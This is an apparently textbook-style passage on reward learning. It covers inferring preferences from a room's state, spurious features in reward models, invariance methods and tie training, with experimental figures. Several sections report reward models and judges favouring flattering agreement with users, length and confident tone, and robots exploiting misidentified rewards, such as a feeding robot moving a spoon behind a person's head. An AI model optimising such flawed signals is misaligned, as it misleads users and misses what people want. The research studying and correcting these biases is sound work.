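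Knowing the spread isn't enough to protect the vase, because a robot that maximises expected reward uses only the mean. It would still break the far-away vase to save two steps. Shah and colleagues tried a version of their algorithm that sampled the whole posterior, but they averaged the samples into a single reward. They suggested that later work could use the spread to plan cautiously or to choose questions for Alice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already combined uncertainty with cautious planning in a related setting, where the robot treats the reward its designer wrote only as evidence of what the designer wants.

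The spread also shows which question is worth asking. Breaking the vase would save 2 points, but there is a one-in-three chance that it would lose Alice 4, so asking her first is worth about 0.67 points on average. If parking the train at the far end would also save the robot two steps, asking about that is worth only 0.14 points, because the chance that Alice minds is 7%.

Changing the prior would be a simpler remedy. A feature without evidence keeps its prior weight, and the far-away vase got zero because the prior was centred on zero. A prior that gave breakages a negative weight would have protected the vase. This would restore the cautious default of the impact penalties, but evidence from the room could override it.

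### An unknown starting point

Robots will seldom know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that treated every starting state as equally likely. The robot now avoided the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the robot's destination, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it.

In the small calculation, a 50% chance that the vase was on Alice's route moves the vase's mean weight from zero to −0.9. The standard deviation stays at 3.3, so the robot should still be very unsure of the weight. It would still break the vase to save two steps, but not to save half a step.

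Leaving the starting point unknown also corrected the weight on carpets. When RLSP was given Alice's starting point, it assigned carpets a small positive weight, because most of the routes she could have taken crossed them. With an unknown start, the possible routes included many that avoided carpets, and the weight fell to almost zero. However, the evidence about vases and apples became weaker. The penalty for breaking the vase on Alice's route shrank because she never came near it in some of the simulated pasts, and the value assigned to apples fell because the basket might already have held some.

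RLSP also requires an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, RLSP learns little and the robot more or less follows the stated reward. If it is too long, an intact vase looks like stronger evidence that Alice was careful, but her goals also look unimportant. Two apples picked in 100 steps, for example, suggest that she doesn't care much about apples. An overestimate can therefore make the robot wrongly conclude that Alice is indifferent to something she was working on.

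### Conflicts with the task

A reward inferred from the room tends to favour leaving the room as it is. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even if she has just asked it to. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a status quo bias and suggests using what the robot learns from the room as a prior, which it updates as it interacts with the person.

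RLSP settles such conflicts by adding the two rewards with a fixed weight. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that when two learned rewards conflict, the robot should become less certain and consider a broader range of rewards. Alice's request to clean up would then make the robot doubt that she likes the mess.

### Learned features and larger worlds

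RLSP adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Deep RLSP, by Lindner and colleagues, samples pasts instead. One neural network predicts the action just before the observed state, another predicts the state before that action, and repeating this takes the simulation further back. The algorithm then simulates forwards from each earlier state, using the current reward, and adjusts the reward weights by the difference in features between the backward and forward simulations. If the current reward favours broken vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase. The backward simulation starts from an intact vase and can't contain a broken one, so the weight on broken vases falls.

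Deep RLSP can also learn its own features, using a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. Deep RLSP still needs a simulator of the environment. When Lindner and colleagues tried to learn a replacement for the simulator, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the real environment.

Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over. From ten snapshots of the cheetah running forwards, it scored an average of 6,917, compared with 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method that rewarded similarity to the snapshots did better at running backwards, but it couldn't learn to balance.

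These experiments test whether Deep RLSP learns what to do. To test whether it also learns what to leave alone, Lindner and colleagues returned to the grid worlds, where it behaved like the original algorithm and again learned almost nothing about the far-away vase. But they used the hand-made features there, because a door in a grid world is just a location and nothing would lead the network to represent it separately. The grid-world experiments therefore don't show whether learned features would include something like a broken vase.

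The simpler method gave broken vases a weight of zero even when the vase stood on Alice's route, because it copied its weights from the features of the observed room, which contained no broken vases. Lindner and colleagues expect that counting intact vases instead would have fixed this, so the zero here came only from the choice to count broken ones.

RLSP also assumes that the robot sees the finished result of Alice's efforts. If it saw her living room the day before she moved house, it might conclude that she likes having it full of packing boxes. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) allows the snapshot to come partway through a task and considers pasts of any length. Its algorithm assigns a probability to each possible goal, and these estimates closely matched the judgements of 200 people.

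In one task, someone has to leave the room partway through spelling a word with letter blocks, and the algorithm estimates which blocks they had touched. A similar estimate would have shown that Alice had probably never gone near the far-away vase. However, the algorithm chooses between a limited number of goals, which is easier than finding a weight for every feature of a room.

### Several snapshots and a search history

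Seeing a room several times also shows which features vary, as repeated demonstrations do. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 people each arranged six sets of household objects in a simulated pantry, fridge or similar space. Where the shelves were identical, people cared more about which objects went together than about which shelf held them. Someone might keep all the mugs together but put them on either the left or the right shelf.

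Variation can also mislead a learner. In Ramachandruni and Chernova's example, a jar of peanut butter appears on different shelves, but its owner wants it near the other sandwich ingredients. A learner that recorded only the shelf would conclude that the owner didn't care where the jar went. The researchers' model lists several acceptable places for each object and also takes into account what is already on the shelves. It reproduced people's arrangements better than earlier models.

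AI agents that work on phones and computers face the same problem with files and past activity. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on requests with unstated limits that an agent could discover by looking around. For instance, a request to delete old documents doesn't cover active projects or files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the results understate how well the models would do on ordinary requests.

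Some preferences leave no trace. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, gave phone agents a fictional user's history of 3,051 events and requests with missing details. An agent can find the user's usual restaurant in the history, but it has to ask how many people are coming tomorrow. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, got 76% of the details in the history right but only 51% of those it needed to ask about. It asked about 44% of that second group, and the other six agents asked about between 11% and 26%. Adding a separate step for clarifying questions made the agents ask about more of the details they needed, but it also led to more unnecessary questions.

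## Why reward models reward accidental features, and when data can correct them

RLSP couldn't infer whether Alice had used up a battery to run her train or to get rid of the battery, because the room would have looked the same either way. Ratings of written answers can be similarly ambiguous. If longer answers are usually also more accurate, the ratings may not show whether the evaluators were rewarding length or accuracy.

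Suppose a reward model trains on four pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and the evaluator always picks the accurate one. The model adds one weight to an answer's score for being accurate and another for being longer. If the accurate answer is also the longer one in all four pairs, it outscores the other answer by the sum of the two weights. Training that starts with both weights at zero then raises them equally at every step, so they end up equal. The table shows what happens if the accurate answer is the shorter one in one or two of the pairs. A small penalty (0.05 times the sum of the squared weights) keeps the weights from growing forever.

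| Pairs where the accurate answer is longer / shorter | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance of preferring the longer of two accurate answers | Chance of preferring a short accurate answer to a long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 83% | 50% |
| 3 / 1 | 2.54 | 0.42 | 60% | 89% |
| 2 / 2 | 2.65 | 0 | 50% | 93% |

A single exception removes about three quarters of the weight on length. If evaluators don't care about length, a large enough dataset with some exceptions would remove the rest, but a million pairs without exceptions would be no better than four.

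Separating features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated takes a great deal of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the difficulty using answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation in the training set rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. Across all of UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, the correlation is 0.63.

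Accidental patterns can also involve which evaluators judged which requests. In one public dataset, one group wrote ordinary requests and judged how helpful the answers were, while another wrote requests meant to provoke bad behaviour and judged how harmless the answers were. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether reward models trained on such data could predict how each group would judge answers to the other's requests. All three of their designs scored just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose once the training data included some requests judged by the other standard.

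### Causal confusion in robots

Researchers call a model's reliance on spurious features causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. The paper also describes a related mistake in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

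Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of causal confusion in rewards learned from comparisons, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labelled according to a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

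| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance. Because this distance becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour a score of 45.0 but gave the robot trained on the true reward only 3.4, which shows that the problem was the learned reward rather than the robot's training.

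The high accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem, because those comparisons contained the same accidental patterns as the training data. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles, drastically improved performance on the reaching task. This amounts to applying a correct relevance mask by hand, which the researchers could do because they knew the true reward.

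### How biased current reward models are

To measure a reward model's bias towards length, a researcher needs pairs of answers that differ in length and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out most side effects of the rewriting. They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. Three people voted on every pair. Four open reward models' preferences differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of the pairs overall.

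**Length.** The models preferred the wordier answer only 60.1% of the time, and some newer models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer in two versions, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model preferred it more often when it was padded, as a model that rewards length would. Several leading models preferred it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

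Language models that act as judges vary just as much. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared how strongly judges and people prefer longer answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less.

**Formatting.** Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time. People mostly did too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. In a more demanding test, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had voted against the longer, more heavily formatted answer. Five reward models picked the winner between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Models would do better on ordinary pairs, and some of the votes were presumably careless. Even so, the lowest-scoring model chose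 the longer, more formatted answer about four times out of five.

**Confident tone.** Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions. They accept that a direct correct answer may deserve a higher score than a hedged correct one, as long as both beat a wrong answer. Hedging only the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

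**Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model had answered correctly, then added a user's suggestion to each. When the suggestion was wrong, the models gave the highest score to agreeing with it in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The older model agreed with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of right ones, so its agreement had little to do with whether the user was right. Removing the direction in the models' internal representations that corresponded to agreement reduced agreement with both right and wrong users, whereas the same technique worked fairly well for length and hedging.

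Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. The test questions expressed opinions on matters such as whether modern art is lazy, so there was no correct answer to give up. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer much more often, roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These biases are hard to measure separately. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that length and flattery are represented in nearly the same region of a reward model, and that a detector trained to catch one also catches the other. A long, flattering answer could therefore score well because of its length or its flattery. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits the problem by excluding pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one, except when length is the bias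 being tested.

### From a slight tilt to a firm preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these biases in the training data for their four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, evaluators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Neither figure shows that evaluators liked the feature itself, since answers with lists or jargon may have been better in other ways.

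The rewritten pairs help separate the two explanations. People preferred lists more strongly in these pairs than in the training data, so they seem to like lists. Their preference for jargon was weaker, which suggests that jargon had been getting credit for something else. The reward models still scored jargon highly and disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs.

A tilt of 54.4% can do this even though it corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that adds 0.18 points for jargon will rank the jargon-filled answer first every time the two answers are otherwise equal. A preference rate of 89.5% could therefore come from a small bonus applied consistently, so we can't infer much about how many points a feature is worth from how often a reward model prefers it.

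Developers can write the missing pairs themselves, as in training methods such as Crome, but they first have to know which features to vary. Invariance learning is meant to identify those features from existing data.

### Relations that hold everywhere

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier learns to look at the background and fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on grass. The link between grass and cows then differs between the countries. The researchers propose keeping only links that are the same in both, such as the link between a cow's shape and the word "cow".

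They call each source of data an environment. For a reward model, the environments might be different topics or different groups of evaluators. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a way of summarising the input, Φ, such that one and the same rule w for turning the summary into a prediction is the best possible rule in every environment:

minimise, over Φ and w, the sum over environments e of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

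subject to: in every environment e, no other rule applied to Φ has a lower error than w

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the summary. The condition requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the researchers also give a practical version. In this version Φ makes the prediction directly, and a penalty applies if multiplying the prediction by some number w other than 1 would reduce the error in any environment:

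minimise, over Φ, the sum over e of [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Their example has two variables and a label. To make it concrete, let X₁ be the quality of an answer, Y the evaluator's rating, and X₂ the warmth of a thank-you note that the evaluator writes afterwards:

X₁ = random, with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

There are two training environments, one with v = 10 and one with v = 20. The best linear predictions of Y have these weights:

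| Features used | Weights when v = 10 | Weights when v = 20 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.091 on X₁, 0.909 on X₂ | 0.048 on X₁, 0.952 on X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on the thank-you note, because the note predicts the rating far better than quality does. Only the weight on quality is the same in both environments, so IRM keeps quality and drops the note. This makes predictions much less accurate in training but more accurate if the note stops predicting the rating. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine an environment that sets X₂ to a million, where the ordinary prediction would be wrong by more than 900,000.

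In the practical version, the result depends on λ. The best single weight on X₂ across both environments is 0.968. With that weight, shrinking the prediction slightly would reduce the error when v = 10, and enlarging it slightly would reduce the error when v = 20, so the penalty applies in both. The two squared slopes sum to 0.78. Relying on X₁ has no penalty, but its total error is about 28 higher. The practical objective therefore favours the thank-you note over quality unless λ is above about 36, and a developer who doesn't already know which feature is accidental has no obvious way to choose λ.

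### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

Even a well-chosen λ may not be enough. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a label that is either 1 or −1 and two clues to it. The first clue is right 90% of the time in every environment. The second is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training, which uses both clues and makes no attempt at invariance, had a test loss of 0.28. The ideal form of IRM used only the first clue and had a loss of 0.18. The practical form had a loss of 0.38, which is worse than ordinary training.

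The practical form failed because it only checks whether rescaling the whole prediction would help. A prediction can pass that check in both environments and still rely on the second clue, and Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. But the practical form did find the correct rule when the first clue was right 75% of the time and the second was right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Its test loss was 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ordinary training.

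Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, the ideal form succeeds only if the environments outnumber the independent features whose link to the label varies. With ten such features, a developer would need at least eleven groups of data, much like the ten ties needed to show indifference to ten features. With fewer groups, some predictor that uses only the accidental features has a lower training error than the correct one.

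The result is worse for non-linear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant on the training environments but still behave like an ordinary one on data that differ enough from them, which is where IRM was meant to help. If the accidental links reverse, its accuracy can be close to zero.

### If the irrelevant feature had been different

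Developers often know which feature they want to exclude. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition for this case. Let Z be the feature that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. Counterfactual invariance means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

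f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For a reward model, invariance to length means that an answer must get the same score as the longer or shorter answer that would have replaced it. Ordinary data never shows both answers, so Veitch and colleagues work out what statistical pattern an invariant predictor would leave in data where Z is recorded, and add a penalty for departing from it. There are two candidate patterns, each with its own penalty. The marginal penalty compares the scores of all long answers with those of all short ones. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for answers with good ratings and answers with bad ratings.

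The conditional and marginal penalties can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 long answers have good ratings, but only 20 of 100 short ones do. A model that scores every well-rated answer 1 and every other answer 0 has no conditional penalty. But its average score is 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, so it has a large marginal penalty. To remove the marginal penalty, the model would have to disagree with many of the ratings.

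The right penalty depends on how the data came about. One of Veitch and colleagues' examples is predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, where the text comes first and influences the votes. If book buyers write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more readily, positive reviews will get more votes without being more useful. The marginal penalty is correct here because the votes partly reflect who the readers are. Another example is predicting a film's star rating from its review. This calls for the conditional penalty because the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text.

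An evaluator reads an AI system's answer before rating it, which resembles the helpfulness case. But if the developers have filtered the data based on both length and rating, the filtering alone can create a link between them, and the conditional penalty may be the right one. A developer who downloads a preference dataset may have no record of such filtering.

Experiments on product reviews showed that the choice of penalty matters. In one test, the researchers attached a meaningless marker to common words such as "the", so that it correlated with the review's score, and measured how often switching the marker changed a model's prediction. The correct, conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy. In another test, where the model predicted whether a review was about clothing, the marginal penalty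 made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

Models trained with the matching penalty also performed better when the accidental link changed direction. Without a penalty, a model predicting helpfulness did worse than chance once the link had reversed strongly enough. The penalized models were slightly less accurate on data like the training set, which is expected because they no longer relied on the accidental link.

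### Passing the test without being invariant

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a penalty of zero and still not be invariant. For example, a reward model might add a point for length to half of all answers and subtract a point for length from the other half. Long and short answers would have the same average score, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem, but lengthening any single answer would change its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of such statistical tests puts any limit on how often a prediction would change if a feature such as length changed.

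They also prove that invariance can be too strict a requirement. If all the variables are discrete, as words are, then in almost every causal model an invariant predictor can use only features that Z doesn't affect. Length affects much of an answer, including how many facts and examples fit into it. If it affected everything the reward model could measure, an invariant reward model would have to give every answer the same score.

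Veitch and colleagues' theory has a milder form of this problem. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm can't use the extra detail, even though it is useful in every setting. An overseer who says that length doesn't matter probably means that padding doesn't matter, and would be unhappy with a reward model that ignored the contents of the additional paragraphs.

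### Stable is not the same as important

IRM uses stability as a substitute for knowing what people care about, but a feature's weight can be stable when people don't care about the feature, or vary when they do. Suppose evaluators in every country and on every topic give half a point extra for a confident tone, because it makes an answer sound expert. The weight on tone is then 0.5 in every environment, so an invariance method will keep it, as it would keep a stable weight on accuracy, even though the evaluators might be annoyed to learn that tone had swayed them. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) recognises that some invariant features are spurious and adds a second statistical filter to remove them. But a filter that uses only the ratings can't take into account what the evaluators would say about tone if asked.

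Lists are a harder case. Voters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred them even when the content was nearly the same. We can't tell from the votes whether lists are easier to read, in which case a reward model should favour them, or only make an answer look well organised.

Conversely, people can care about a feature whose value to them varies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a good summary is more concise than good creative writing. If the reward model's input identifies the task, the model can learn a stable rule, such as staying close to the ideal length for that task. It can't do this when the value differs between people and it has no information about them. In another of their examples, medical experts like technical detail more than untrained users do. Suppose jargon is worth 2 points to the experts and −2 to everyone else, and each group supplies half the ratings.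 Ordinary training on the combined ratings gives jargon a weight of zero. IRM, with the two groups as environments, finds no weight that suits both, so it also drops jargon, just as it would if nobody cared about it.

Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge what counts as spurious in each application. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking evaluators for their reasons and deliberately varying features instead of collecting whatever ratings come in. An evaluator who says that tone shouldn't count gives the developers a reason to remove a weight even if it is stable. If the experts and the other users each say how much jargon they want, the developers can keep a feature they would have discarded based on the combined data. More ratings of the same kind would not correct either mistake.

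## Training reward models on pairs that should score the same

Developers can also write the pairs their data lacks. If padding shouldn't affect the score, they can pad an answer and label the original and padded versions as a tie. But they may not know which accidental features a reward model will pick up, and a rewrite meant to change only the style can easily change the content too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that has a language model list what should matter and treats everything else as irrelevant, so it doesn't need a list of irrelevant features.

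### Rewrites that change one attribute

Crome starts with about 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads both answers and names five attributes that should decide the rating. In one example, the user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

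Gemini then changes one attribute at a time, making it worse in the winning answer and better in the losing answer, which gives ten rewrites per pair. In the less accurate version of the winning answer, greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. Crome labels the original winning answer as better than each worsened version, and each improved version as better than the original losing answer. These pairs teach the reward model to be sensitive to the attributes on the list.

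Some rewrites change more than one attribute. A language model checks them, and in this example it rejected an attempt to make the losing answer more concise. But it accepted a "less clear" version of the winning answer that was also less complete, because it left out how the gases warm the planet.

Some side effects of rewriting are hard to avoid. For example, making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. If the reward gives c points for the extra content and l points for the extra length, the pair only shows that c + l is positive. Crome uses ties, which are pairs that should score the same, to separate c from l.

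### Three ways to make a tie

Crome's standard method pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question. If both answers are about global warming and the question is about baking bread, neither is useful, so Crome labels them a tie. One answer's extra content no longer earns points, but its extra length still earns l, so training on the tie pushes l towards zero. This method doesn't require rewriting the answers, and it can work on features nobody has thought of.

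However, a reward model can satisfy these ties by checking relevance first. If it gives a point for a bulleted list only when the answer is on topic, it scores every tied pair equally but still rewards bullet points in ordinary use. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this as the aim when they write that a model trained on these ties learns to reward bullet points only in relevant answers.

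Another method keeps the original question and rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labels the rewrite and the winner a tie. Checking relevance doesn't help the reward model recognize these ties. But the contents never match perfectly, so one answer may still be better. The rewrite also tends to equalize features that change with content, such as length, so the reward model learns nothing about them from the tie.

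The simplest method pairs an answer with a paraphrase. Paraphrasing can change the meaning by accident, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that it doesn't produce the variety of styles a reward model has to score in use. They may have reduced the variety further by telling the language model to keep the style the same.

### The loss and the theorem

Crome adds the half-vote tie loss to the usual loss for preferences:

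loss = Σ over preference pairs of −log σ(better − worse) + λ × Σ over ties of tie loss

Here "better" and "worse" are the two answers' scores, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much the ties count. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in front of the tie term, which would push tied answers apart. The text describes pulling them together, so this must be a misprint.)

Before training, Crome discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. It keeps a tie only if that model gives one answer more than a 70% chance of being better, and a preference pair only if the model gives the better answer less than an 80% chance. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

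Srivastava and colleagues also prove that training on rewrites can recover the true reward under idealised assumptions. Every attribute has just two possible values, and the true reward depends only on relevant attributes, taken singly or in pairs. The learner sees the exact difference in true reward between an answer and its rewrite, not just which is better. Each rewrite flips one relevant attribute and changes nothing else. The irrelevant attributes are then identical within each pair, so they can't explain any difference in reward. With k relevant attributes, ℓ irrelevant ones and m rewrites, the error in the learned weights is at most proportional to

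R × (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m))

where R is the combined size of all but the largest weights in the true reward. If only a few weights differ from zero, R is zero and the learner recovers the reward perfectly. Otherwise, going from a thousand irrelevant attributes to a million raises the square-root term by only about 40%.

The theorem covers the rewrites but not the ties. It also assumes that making an answer more complete doesn't make it longer. In fact it often does, which is why Crome needs ties.

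### How well Crome works

The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that mixes answers from different questions. It labels an answer to the right question as better than an answer to another question, and labels two off-topic answers as a tie. RRM takes less compute than Crome because it doesn't rewrite answers, but its pairs don't isolate an attribute such as accuracy.

Srivastava and colleagues tested both methods on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table gives the percentages for reward models built on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each reward model took a question and both answers as input and picked one answer.

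| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| Average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |

Nearly all of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard, Crome lost to RRM in four of the seven settings tested. When Gemma-2-9B-IT scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley-Terry model, Crome got 65.83 and RRM 69.15. Crome also lost in both settings that used Qwen2.5-7B, and when a weaker model than Gemini did the rewriting (68.75 against 72.04). Many of the wrong answers in Chat-Hard respond to a slightly different question from the one asked. This may favour RRM, which trains directly on answers to the wrong question.

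Adding any of the three kinds of ties to Crome's training worked better than using the rewrites alone. Unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while content-matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, a test of insensitivity. Crome's preferences matched UltraFeedback's labels slightly less often than the ordinary model's did (74.02% against 74.55%), as one would expect if accidental features had helped predict those labels.

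Each reward model also chose the best of several answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and called the rest ties. On harmful requests, the chosen answer was harmful 39.4% of the time with Crome, 41.7% with RRM and 42.1% with the ordinary reward model. With only two answers, all three rates were between 32% and 33%, so all three reward models picked harmful answers more often when they had more answers to choose from.

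### Tie training

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies ties without Crome's rewrites. Its method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers to DPO's training data and picks each winner at random. Over many pairs this has the same effect as half votes, but developers don't have to change the loss.

An irrelevant feature can gain weight because winners have more of it on average, or because it goes along with a feature that does matter. More data of the same kind removes neither cause. For a linear model with small score differences, Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the weight remains after tie training:

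remaining share ≤ αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. The average squared difference in the irrelevant feature is v in ordinary pairs and t in ties. If there are several irrelevant features, the formula assumes that they vary equally and independently. When ties make up a quarter of the data and t equals v, at most 75% of the weight remains. If t is instead five times v, at most 37.5% remains, so it helps to choose ties with large differences in style.

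In one experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network on data in which irrelevant features correlated with quality, then tested it on data in which they reversed the correlation. After ordinary training, the network was right only about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties (pairs that should score the same) made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

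The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. Features such as price and distance determined which hotel was better. The building's age and the lobby's size correlated with quality in the training data but didn't affect it. After ordinary training, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels similar to those in training, and 64% of the time when the researchers reversed the correlation. Adding tied pairs to the training data raised the second figure to 87% and left the first unchanged.

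*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the researchers on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on ties can reduce the weight of features nobody has listed, as long as some tied pairs happen to differ in them. It suggests producing more ties by having a language model change an answer in many ways that shouldn't affect its quality, then checking that the quality is the same.

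A tie changes the reward model more when the model's scores for the two answers are further apart, so *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) selects the ties with the largest score gaps. In another version of the hotel task, accuracy with the link reversed was 92.1% after training on 500 ties selected this way, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

A tie can make a model rely more on irrelevant features. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 3 points for being long and 1 point for containing a list. A tie pairs a long answer that has no list with a short answer that has one, so the long answer scores 2 points higher. Training narrows this gap by lowering the weight on length and raising the weight on lists. If answers often differ in whether they contain a list but seldom differ much in length, irrelevant features will then affect scores more than before.

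### Removing a feature without ties

Wang and colleagues (2025) penalize statistical dependence between what the reward model computes and a chosen feature, such as length. Their penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, such as the reward model's values for long and short answers. This requires no rewritten answers, but the developers have to know which feature to choose. Like the penalties of Veitch and colleagues, this penalty can be zero even if padding a particular answer would change its score. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* addresses several features at once, including wordiness and an agreeable tone, by building invariance to them into the training objective.

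ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, called heads, that share the rest of the network. Training makes one head track answer length closely and keeps the other uncorrelated with length, while together they must predict the evaluators' choices. Developers then discard the length head and keep the other. This method suits a single feature that is easy to measure. But if longer answers in the training data are more informative, some of the credit for that information goes to the length head and is lost when developers discard it.

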